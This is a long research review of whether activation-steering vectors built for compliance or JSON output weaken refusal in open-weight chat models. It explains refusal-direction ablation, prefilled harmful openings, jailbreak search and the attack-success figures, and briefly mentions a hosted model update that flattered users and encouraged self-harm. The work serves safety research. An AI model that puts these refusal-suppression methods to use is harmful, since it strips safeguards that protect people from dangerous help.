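# Can directions that make open-weight models more compliant also make them comply with harmful requests?

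## Directions, compliance and refusal in open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train the chat versions to follow users' instructions but refuse harmful ones. Researchers can also adjust a trained model without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector, called a direction, to the numbers the model computes as it runs. Depending on the direction, the model may flatter users less or follow prompts more readily. The second effect is useful, but a direction that makes a model follow instructions better might also make it obey harmful ones.

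### What a direction is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines parameters, which include weights, as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations, the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, change with the prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to compute which token is likely to come next.

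A list of numbers is also a point in space, and two points have a direction between them. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used this to capture single instructions. They took a plain request, "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the same request with a demand for valid JSON (a structured data format) at the end. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each version, subtracted the plain one from the other, and averaged the result over many such pairs:

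direction = average activation with the instruction − average activation without it

The subtraction cancels out the footballer, because he is in both versions, and averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The remaining difference roughly represents "answer in JSON". This method, called difference-in-means, also works for traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which researchers obtain by applying the same subtraction to groups of responses that differ in a personality trait.

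Activation steering puts the direction back in while the model answers a new prompt:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it. The direction is the difference, (2, 0), and steering at strength 0.5 moves a new activation of (0, 4) to (1, 4). A negative strength moves activations in the opposite direction, and too large a strength garbles the output. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer can get the original model back by no longer adding the vector.

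### Four things that go by the name of compliance

A compliance direction, in the broad sense, is any direction that makes a model more likely to do what a prompt asks. This definition covers several behaviours, and findings about one may be weak evidence about the others.

In its narrowest sense, compliance means meeting a constraint. Stolfo and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a constraint on format, length or wording, such as answering in at most three sentences or avoiding a given word. They chose this definition, which does not address harm, to separate following an instruction from knowing the subject. A short script can check whether an answer meets such a constraint.

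Compliance can also mean answering borderline requests, which look dangerous but are safe, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Its annotators sorted replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Developers who complain that a model is not compliant enough often mean that it falsely refuses safe prompts like these.

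Models may also agree with the user, which is studied as sycophancy. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers typically vary a signal from the user, such as a stated political view, and check whether the model's judgment changes in response. They also study social sycophancy, which is excessive praise and validation that need not change the model's underlying judgment.

Harmful compliance is giving a harmful answer to a request that the model's developers trained it to refuse. The safety question is about this behaviour, and the other three are at best indirect evidence for it. For example, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that steering that lowered sycophancy did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, and steering that raised sycophancy barely changed refusal.

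False refusal and harmful compliance look connected in some models. In the *XSTest* results, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, and it fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. One Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts and fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. But GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts and complied with only one unsafe prompt. The comparison is between whole models from 2023, which differ in many ways, but it still shows that training can keep both false refusals and harmful compliance low. It is harder to say whether adding one vector can do the same, since the same vector is added whether a prompt is safe or unsafe.

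### One direction for refusal

Modern work on this question starts with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found one direction that controlled refusal, computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

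Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction, by subtracting the part of the activations that lay along it, reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The two results are stronger evidence together than either is alone. A model that stops refusing after an intervention might simply be damaged, and one that starts refusing everything might have been pushed crudely toward "no". A single vector that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added looks much more like part of the mechanism. A permanent edit to the weights with the same effect as removing the vector left most knowledge and mathematics scores close to where they had been, although accuracy on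 a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, warned that their findings might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and left open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Because the vector comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, it could just as well represent "harm" or "danger".

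*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) again found, in the newer models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that removing the direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. Removing it barely changed the probability of correct letters on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which suggests that the direction controls whether the model answers and has little to do with its knowledge. Other papers found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions for 11 categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

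### Who can change the model

How much a compliance direction matters for safety depends on what outsiders can reach. Two situations need separate treatment.

In the hosted case, a developer steers a model and serves it over the internet, and everyone else can only send prompts. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this case most clearly. The developer builds the direction from harmless data, for a harmless purpose, and applies it to every request. An attacker cannot see the activations or change the direction, and may not know it exists. The attacker can send a harmful request unchanged, or can use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusal, and have a program keep rewriting it based on the model's replies. The developer causes any loss of safety by accident, and attackers benefit from it.

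When a model's weights are released, outsiders can steer the model, retrain it, or edit it permanently. They can also switch off any filter the developer supplied to screen prompts and answers, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

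The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes several groups of outsiders, including ordinary users, who leave the weights unchanged and rely on published jailbreaks, and skilled developers, who modify models with public tools on modest hardware. An open-weight release reaches all of these groups at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best hosted systems.

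An open-weight model can be in either the hosted or the released case. If a company downloads the model, steers it and offers it through a website, the company's customers are in the hosted case. Xiong and colleagues assumed this setup in their experiments on open-weight models. For anyone who downloads the same model directly, it is in the released case.

The baseline for judging risk also differs between open-weight and hosted models. A person who holds the weights can already suppress refusal on purpose, as the 2024 results showed, so only the additional risk from a compliance direction matters. Policy writers call this marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a hosted model, the natural comparison is with the same service before steering, when attackers could use only prompts.

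### How researchers score refusal and attack success

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) defines two rates that recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response, and false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. The requests come from public test sets such as HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests. Deciding what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer is harder than calculating the rates.

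The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and is not an error message or a block by the provider. Such rules make two kinds of error. *XSTest* asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and its phrase search marked the helpful reply as a refusal because it opened by saying sorry about the hamster. The opposite error occurs when a model refuses without using a stock phrase, as in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), where a model trained only on explanations responded to a question about blowing up a house by calling the act illegal and dangerous.

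The second error is the costly one for safety research, because it inflates attack success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. A classifier trained for HarmBench overstated it by 0.01. Many of the supposed successes were vague or incoherent, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make the model less capable as well as less guarded. Their own scoring rule therefore asks for more than the absence of a refusal:

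score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a reply that doesn't refuse but has no useful content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Most researchers now use another language model to judge whether a reply complies or refuses, but their instructions to it vary. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tells its judge to count a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. Li and colleagues add a third label for replies that make no sense. This matters in steering experiments because strong steering can make a model produce nonsense, which a phrase search would count as compliance. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a phrase search reported consistently higher attack success than language-model judges did, and its agreement with them was between 0.07 and 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

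Language-model judges also disagree with each other. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common evaluators on the same human-labelled replies. One counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a success, while others require a specific answer. In a set of 330 replies without outright refusals, about a third of those the JailbreakBench judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. The best evaluator, which splits the harmful question into parts and scores each one, wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes.

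*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on replies to adversarial prompts. The HarmBench classifier, which looked nearly unbiased in the study by Souly and colleagues, was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests. The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because the newer study labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the flat refusals that any judge gets right. The errors were still large enough to change conclusions. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

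Xiong and colleagues measured attack success with that same HarmBench classifier, and measured refusals of harmless prompts with a small model trained to detect rejections. Using the same judge for the steered and unsteered models removes only part of the problem, because steering changes how a model writes, sometimes by design, and the accuracy of judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* varied with the model whose replies they graded. Judging errors could therefore account for a rise of a few points in attack success after steering. A rise of several tens of points is harder to explain that way, particularly if it also appears in the ratings of a second judge or a human reader.

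## Why pushing a model toward compliance could weaken refusal

There are two main arguments for expecting a compliance direction to increase harmful compliance, even if a developer adds it only to get valid JSON or fewer false refusals. The geometric argument is that the added vector may point partly away from refusal. The other argument concerns the first few words of a reply, where safety training has much of its effect.

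### Refusal as a score with a threshold

Suppose a model refuses whenever one number, computed from its activations, is above a threshold. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and w the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The number is the dot product w·h, which measures how far h extends along w. This simplification is a reasonable starting point because Arditi and colleagues could turn refusal off and on with one vector.

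Steering with a vector v at strength α gives a new score:

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Because w has length 1, the change in the score is

shift = α × (length of v) × (cosine similarity of v and w)

This formula does not include the prompt, so steering shifts every request's score by the same amount. Whether a refusal turns into an answer depends on that request's score before steering.

In an illustrative example, the threshold is 0 and the steering vector has length 4 at the chosen strength. Its cosine similarity with w is −0.3, so it lowers every score by 1.2.

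| Request | Score before | Score after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 3.0 | 1.8 | Model still refuses |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 0.8 | −0.4 | Model now answers |
| Harmless, but wrongly refused | 0.5 | −0.7 | Model now answers |

The developer gets the intended benefit, and a safety test that uses only direct requests shows no change. But some jailbreaks that used to fail now work, because what Xiong and colleagues call the "safety margin" has shrunk. In this example, that margin is the distance between a harmful request's score and the threshold.

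A weaker push would have worked better here. With any shift between 0.5 and 0.8, the model answers the harmless request and still refuses both harmful ones. This works only if the jailbroken request scores higher than the harmless one. If the order is reversed, any shift that gets the harmless request answered also gets the jailbroken one answered. At the same cosine, a vector longer than 10 would do worse, because the model would answer the direct harmful request too.

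A cosine of −0.3 needs an explanation, because its magnitude is about 19 times what chance would typically give. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The squares of a vector's cosines with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096 and a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 1/64. A random vector of length 4 therefore typically shifts the score by only about 0.06, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. One that lowers the score would typically need a length of about 51 to get the jailbroken request answered.

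Some compliance vectors can be expected to oppose refusal because of how they were built. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies to harmless requests. Their JSON vector came from a contrast that involved no refusals, so the geometric argument alone gives little reason to expect it to weaken refusal.

### The first words of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its reply begins. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to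 16.4% when they made its replies begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words.

Conversely, when a reply already contained the opening of a harmful answer, safety-trained models continued it more often as the opening grew longer, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful answers, and found that they differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*.

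Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals do not naturally begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a theorem that helps explain why safety training mostly changes the opening words of a refusal. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the training gradient for that word shrinks toward zero along with ε. Training then has little effect on later words, which the base model would have produced anyway. In the Llama models tested, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few words but only to around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

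Steering with a compliance vector changes how replies begin. A vector for helpfulness makes an affirmative opening more likely, and one for JSON favours an opening brace. Xiong and colleagues propose that this push moves the model away from its usual refusal openings, and that the model then tends to continue as it began. They report that the largest changes in token probabilities came at the start of the reply. This mechanism does not require the vector to overlap with w. A model can still refuse inside a JSON object, but it has to do so without the opening that training reinforced most.

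A small drop in how often a model opens with a refusal can help an attacker who tries repeatedly a great deal. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time on some harmful request, which is odds of 49 to 1. If steering lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by 2, the refusal rate drops to about 87%. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one reply that doesn't open with a refusal rises from about 18% to about 75%. Not every such reply would be harmful, and real attempts are not independent, but a model only slightly more willing to comply could become much easier to jailbreak in this way.

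The strength of the opening-token argument depends on how developers trained the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced harder examples in stages, which raised the average suppression of unsafe replies' tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to write a short assessment of the request before they answer, which moves the main effect of training from the opening phrase to that assessment. Pushing models like these toward "Sure" should weaken their refusals less.

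Pushing a model toward compliance might still weaken refusal after a reply has opened safely. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, so a long safe opening does not guarantee a safe reply. Developers also commonly add a steering vector at every token the model writes, so the push continues after the opening.

### More than one refusal direction

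The score formula used a single w, but more than one direction can affect refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes cones of refusal directions. Each cone consists of a few perpendicular vectors and all their mixtures with no negative weights. Adding vectors sampled from these cones made models refuse more, and removing them made models refuse less. The larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions.

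With five refusal directions there are five scores, and steering shifts each by its own α(w·v). A steering vector with a cosine near zero to the direction a researcher extracted may still oppose one of the others, so that cosine is only weak evidence that steering will leave refusal intact. The extra directions add little risk from random vectors, though. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 4 typically has a component of only about 0.14 inside any given five-dimensional space, so it cannot shift any of the five scores by more than that.

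The effect also depends on how the model combines the scores. If it refuses whenever any score is high, a steering vector has to lower all of them to prevent refusal. If it adds the scores together, lowering one may be enough.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* proposes that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, and that each kind also has its own features, which mostly affect how the refusal sounds. The paper took a direction from each of 11 categories of refusal, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Adding any of these directions to a Gemma 2 model at high strength made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so in that sense all 11 work like a single control. Removing a single category's direction turned at most 14% of the Gemma model's earlier refusals into non-refusals,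 and at most 39% of a Llama 3 model's, although one direction reached 73.5% in a Qwen model. Removing a direction drawn from all the categories together turned between 70% and 87% of refusals into non-refusals across the three models.

A compliance vector that opposes what different kinds of refusal have in common should therefore weaken many of them, while one that opposes only the features specific to one category might have little effect. The two experiments add to a refusal direction or remove it completely, so neither quite matches compliance steering, which subtracts a fixed amount along that direction.

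*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals that have nothing to do with harm, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable (for example, because it asked about something that doesn't exist), one was inappropriate to answer, and each of these had a near-identical twin that a model should answer. Subtracting each model's activations on the twins gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. In all six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

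Pushing 1 unit against the knowledge-refusal direction would lower the safety-refusal score by 0.7 to 0.8, according to the score formula. So a developer who only wants a model to stop replying that it doesn't know may also weaken its safety refusals. Son and colleagues added the directions to make models refuse more, but did not test pushing against them. The size of the effect they found varied a lot between model families.

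They also decoded how the common part of the two directions affects the model's word choice in the final layer, and found that it favours "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The reasons for refusing, such as privacy or missing information, become distinct only in the last few layers. The two arguments are closer than they first appear, because if w is partly a preference for "sorry" over "sure", a vector that encourages affirmative openings will tend to have a negative cosine with w.

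The refusal direction w can also differ between versions of the same model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in three ways, by imitating example replies, by imitating replies with written reasoning, and by learning from pairs of better and worse replies. Although the prompts came from the same sources, the resulting refusal directions differed from the base model's and from each other. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinct direction in all three models. A steering vector that is nearly perpendicular to w in one version of a model may therefore not be nearly perpendicular to it in a fine-tuned version. This is a problem for open-weight models because people often fine-tune them.

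### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether the refusal direction represents harm, and found that models represent harm and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Harmful requests grouped together at the earlier position whether or not the model refused them, while requests at the later position grouped by whether the model then refused or complied.

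To check that this was more than a pattern in the activations, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though it makes models refuse harmless requests without the added question. Zhao and colleagues also report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

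A compliance vector could lead to a harmful answer by making the request look harmless to the model, or by making refusal less likely without changing the model's recognition of harm. Xiong and colleagues favour the first mechanism as part of their explanation, since steering moved the activations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. Jailbreaks show that both are possible. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a role-play attack lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, an attack that rewords the request did the opposite, and one that disguises it as code lowered both.

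The layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. A vector that opposes one of them at layer 12 is therefore likely to oppose the other, but this is much less likely in the late layers.

They also found that signs of harm and refusal often came back while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late for it to switch to refusing. This fits the opening-token argument well. The model has the information it needs to refuse but doesn't use it once it has started to answer.

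*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to use that leftover information in a small Qwen model under attack. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusal of harmful requests to between 71% and 83% in the best settings, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless requests. A monitor that only read the information caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms. The score formula would suggest this difference, because adding a vector moves harmful and harmless requests together, while a monitor can flag only the harmful ones.

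### How later layers change a shift

The score formula is exact only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers take the changed activations as input and can shrink the shift or create a new one.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed the output of one attention layer (the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens), another attention layer often contributed more. Components that normally lower the score of the leading candidate for the next token also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the score that token had lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons could often account for most of a layer's repair, while many others made small changes that partly cancelled out. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists another cause among earlier findings, a rescaling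 step before each layer that scales up the rest of the residual stream when one part is missing.

Suppose later layers repaired 70% of the shift in the worked example. The drop would shrink from 1.2 to 0.36, and the model would again refuse both the jailbroken request, at 0.44, and the harmless one, at 0.14. The repair would undo the benefit to the developer as well as the harm. But these studies deleted something the model had computed itself, and an added vector may not trigger the same repair.

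Later layers can also create a shift where there was none. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* constructed a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the standard one. Removing either of them still reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. For small pushes, the shift at a later layer is approximately

later shift ≈ α(w·Jv)

where w is now the refusal direction at that later layer and J is a matrix that describes how small changes travel through the layers in between. Even if w·v is zero, w·Jv may not be. J also varies with the prompt, so the shift no longer has to be the same for every request. It could be larger for harmless requests than for harmful ones, which would be convenient, or the other way round.

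Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal vectors take effect. They made vectors by three different methods and added them at the same layer. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet the connections that mattered for one typically overlapped by about 90% or more with those that mattered for another. Each set of connections could also carry most of another vector's effect. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and still do nearly the same thing. All three methods aimed at refusal, though, so the result doesn't show that a vector for JSON or politeness would work through the same connections.

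### What each explanation predicts

If a steering vector raises attack success because it overlaps with the refusal direction w, attack success should rise with steering strength and with how closely the vector points opposite to w. Reversing the vector should make the model refuse more, and subtracting its component along w should remove most of the increase in attack success. Li and colleagues test this by checking whether the vector's cosine similarity with w predicts the change in attack success.

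Refusal may also be fragile enough that any large disturbance breaks it. The score formula gives no reason to expect this from random vectors of ordinary length, but Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random directions did break refusal. If fragility is the main cause, a vector and its reverse should do similar damage, length should matter much more than direction, and the model should probably get worse at other things too.

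If the harm comes only through the opening tokens, a JSON vector should cause it even when the vector is perpendicular to w. Steering that begins after the first few tokens should also be much safer, and models whose safety training extends further into the reply should lose less of their refusal behavior.

The overlap and openings explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because a vector that makes "sure" more likely relative to "sorry" will often oppose w too. The most informative experiments would use vectors that change how replies begin but have almost no effect on w at any layer, and vectors that oppose w but leave the first words unchanged.

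## Experiments that steer models toward instruction-following

Steering can make a model follow formatting rules better without retraining, so developers have a practical reason to use it. Stolfo and colleagues measured this benefit on four small chat models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Xiong and colleagues later built a JSON vector by the same method and tested how it affected refusal.

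### What steering adds to a written instruction

Stolfo and colleagues used 163 prompts from IFEval, a public test set whose instructions a script can check, such as writing only in lowercase. When they left the formatting instruction out of the prompt, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, for example when an answer contained no commas. Adding the matching vector raised this to about 30%. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a similar starting point, 7% to 12%, on the same kind of test.

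But most users who want JSON ask for it. When the prompt included the instruction, the four models followed it 60% to 90% of the time without steering. Steering noticeably improved two of them, and only Phi-3's gain was statistically significant.

Length was easier to control. When prompts asked Phi-3 for at most a set number of sentences, from one to five, a conciseness vector made the model keep to each limit significantly more often. In one example with no stated limit, increasing the steering strength shortened a film plot from 324 words to 23.

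Stolfo and colleagues built steering vectors from instructions to avoid a particular word, but adding them made the model more likely to use that word. To suppress the word, they had to build a vector for including it and subtract that instead.

They also had GPT-4o grade the quality of the answers. Steering lowered the grades slightly, about as much as writing the instruction in the prompt did. In a few cases, steering produced nonsense or repetition.

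For format instructions, they did not use a fixed strength. They scaled each direction to length 1, giving u, and computed a separate strength for each activation h:

strength = (average of activation·u on prompts with the instruction) − h·u

Suppose activations on prompts that ask for JSON extend 8 units along u on average. An activation that extends 3 units gets a push of 5, and one that already extends 8 gets none. Steering therefore shifts the refusal score by different amounts for different requests, whereas a fixed strength would shift every score by the same amount. A harmful request that doesn't mention JSON is likely to get one of the larger pushes.

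Some newer methods are more selective. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) applies steering only to the values the model has stored for the tokens that state the instruction, so the steering should not affect a harmful request with no formatting instruction.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A model that follows instructions more readily may follow the wrong person's instructions. Developers expect the rules in their system prompt to override the user's instructions, but models often follow the user instead. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to correct this in Llama-3.1-8B by drawing on a kind of conflict that the model resolves more predictably. When a prompt attributed one instruction to a majority and the opposite one to a minority, the majority's instruction influenced the first token of the reply at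 least as much as the minority's in 71% of cases. When the system prompt conflicted with the user, the system prompt's instruction influenced the first token at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases.

Zeng tried to make the model treat the system prompt as it treats a majority. Zeng took the model's average activation on prompts where a majority conflicts with a minority, subtracted its average activation on prompts where the system prompt conflicts with the user, and added the difference to the model's activations on new prompts of the second kind.

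Zeng concluded that the vector strengthens instruction-following whether the instruction comes from the system prompt or the user. In one test, Zeng asked for the capital of China, with one of the two requiring fewer than 5 words and the other at least 30. Answers became shorter as the vector's strength increased, whichever one set the lower limit. In another test, one required the word "like" at least ten times and the other fewer than twice. At high strength, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt required more uses, and 339 times when the user did.

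The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It comes from case studies, and within each conflict the vector moved the output in the same direction, toward shorter text or toward more repetition of "like". Damage to the model could produce similar changes, and at the highest strength the answer about China was incoherent ("I is a fascinating city known at the West.").

Zeng's control, a random vector of the same magnitude, also shortened the answer at high strengths when the system prompt specified a short one, so some of the effect may come from the vector's magnitude rather than its direction. When the user asked for a short answer, the answer stayed at about one word at every strength of the random vector.

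None of these prompts was harmful. But if Zeng is right, the same vector would strengthen a user's instruction to ignore safety rules, which could be a problem for a hosted service that keeps those rules in the system prompt.

### Two harmless vectors and 400 harmful requests

Xiong and colleagues tested harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply, and a JSON vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They set the JSON vector's strength adaptively, as Stolfo and colleagues had.

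To measure the benefits, they used 100 other harmless instructions and 100 formatting prompts. To measure compliance with harmful requests, they sent each model all 400 HarmBench requests, first as written and then through an automated jailbreak search.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, without steering | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless prompts refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
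| Valid JSON, without steering | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| Attack success, direct requests, without steering | 0% | 2% | 3.25% |
| Attack success, direct requests, compliance vector | 16% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| Attack success, direct requests, JSON vector | 11.5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Attack success, jailbreak search, without steering | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| Attack success, jailbreak search, compliance vector | 94.25% | 81.25% | 93.5% |
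| Attack success, jailbreak search, JSON vector | 88.75% | 79.5% | 90.25% |

Both vectors had the intended effect in all three models, but both also raised attack success in all three. On Gemma, a developer might at least see a trade-off, since false refusals fell from 18% to 1%. On Llama 3, the compliance vector did far more harm than good. It removed two false refusals in 100 harmless prompts, but the model gave harmful answers to 146 more of the 400 harmful requests.

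These figures may understate the benefit because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused the borderline prompts in *XSTest* far more often, so a compliance vector could remove more false refusals there.

Xiong and colleagues may also have made the compliance vector seem to increase harmful compliance more than it needs to, because of how they chose its strength. They tuned the strength on Llama 3 to get a low refusal rate on 100 harmful requests without a loss of answer quality, then used the same strength on the other models. A developer who wanted fewer false refusals would measure refusals of harmless requests instead, and might well choose a lower strength.

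General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the compliance results, because it should have lowered their scores on harmless questions too. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 100 such questions with those of a reference model, and all three models scored higher after compliance steering.

### How far to trust the numbers

The rises under the compliance vector are probably too large for judging errors to explain. The JSON rises, of 11.5 to 18 percentage points on direct requests, are less certain because JSON steering changes the format the judge reads.

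Xiong and colleagues also used two automatic judges to count refusals on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests. One was the small detector they used to measure false refusals, and the other was a language model fine-tuned for SorryBench. Steering reduced refusals for every model and every vector under both judges, but the size of the reduction differed between them.

| Refusals of harmful SorryBench requests | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
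|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, without steering | 85% | 25% | 85% |
| Small detector, compliance vector | 79% | 11% | 53% |
| Small detector, JSON vector | 75% | 23% | 70% |
| Language-model judge, without steering | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Language-model judge, compliance vector | 83% | 30% | 68% |
| Language-model judge, JSON vector | 86% | 83% | 85% |

Before steering, Llama 3 refused 25% of the requests according to one judge and 86% according to the other. The small detector seems to miss many of Llama 3's refusals, so Llama 3 may also have refused more than 2% of the harmless prompts before steering.

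The drops for the JSON vector were only 3 to 5 points when scored by the language-model judge. Chance alone could produce differences that small on a sample of 100 requests, the number used for tuning. The JSON vector's effect looks much smaller on SorryBench than on HarmBench, although refusal rate and attack success measure different things.

The results for Llama 3 also changed between runs. In a second comparison, which included a safety-aware vector, the compliance vector raised attack success on direct requests from 4% to 36%, close to the first result. Under jailbreak search, it raised attack success from 73% to 93%, compared with 71% to 81.25% in the main results. Xiong and colleagues mention attack success of up to 99%, but the highest rate in their tables is 94.25%.

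### Steering combined with jailbreak search

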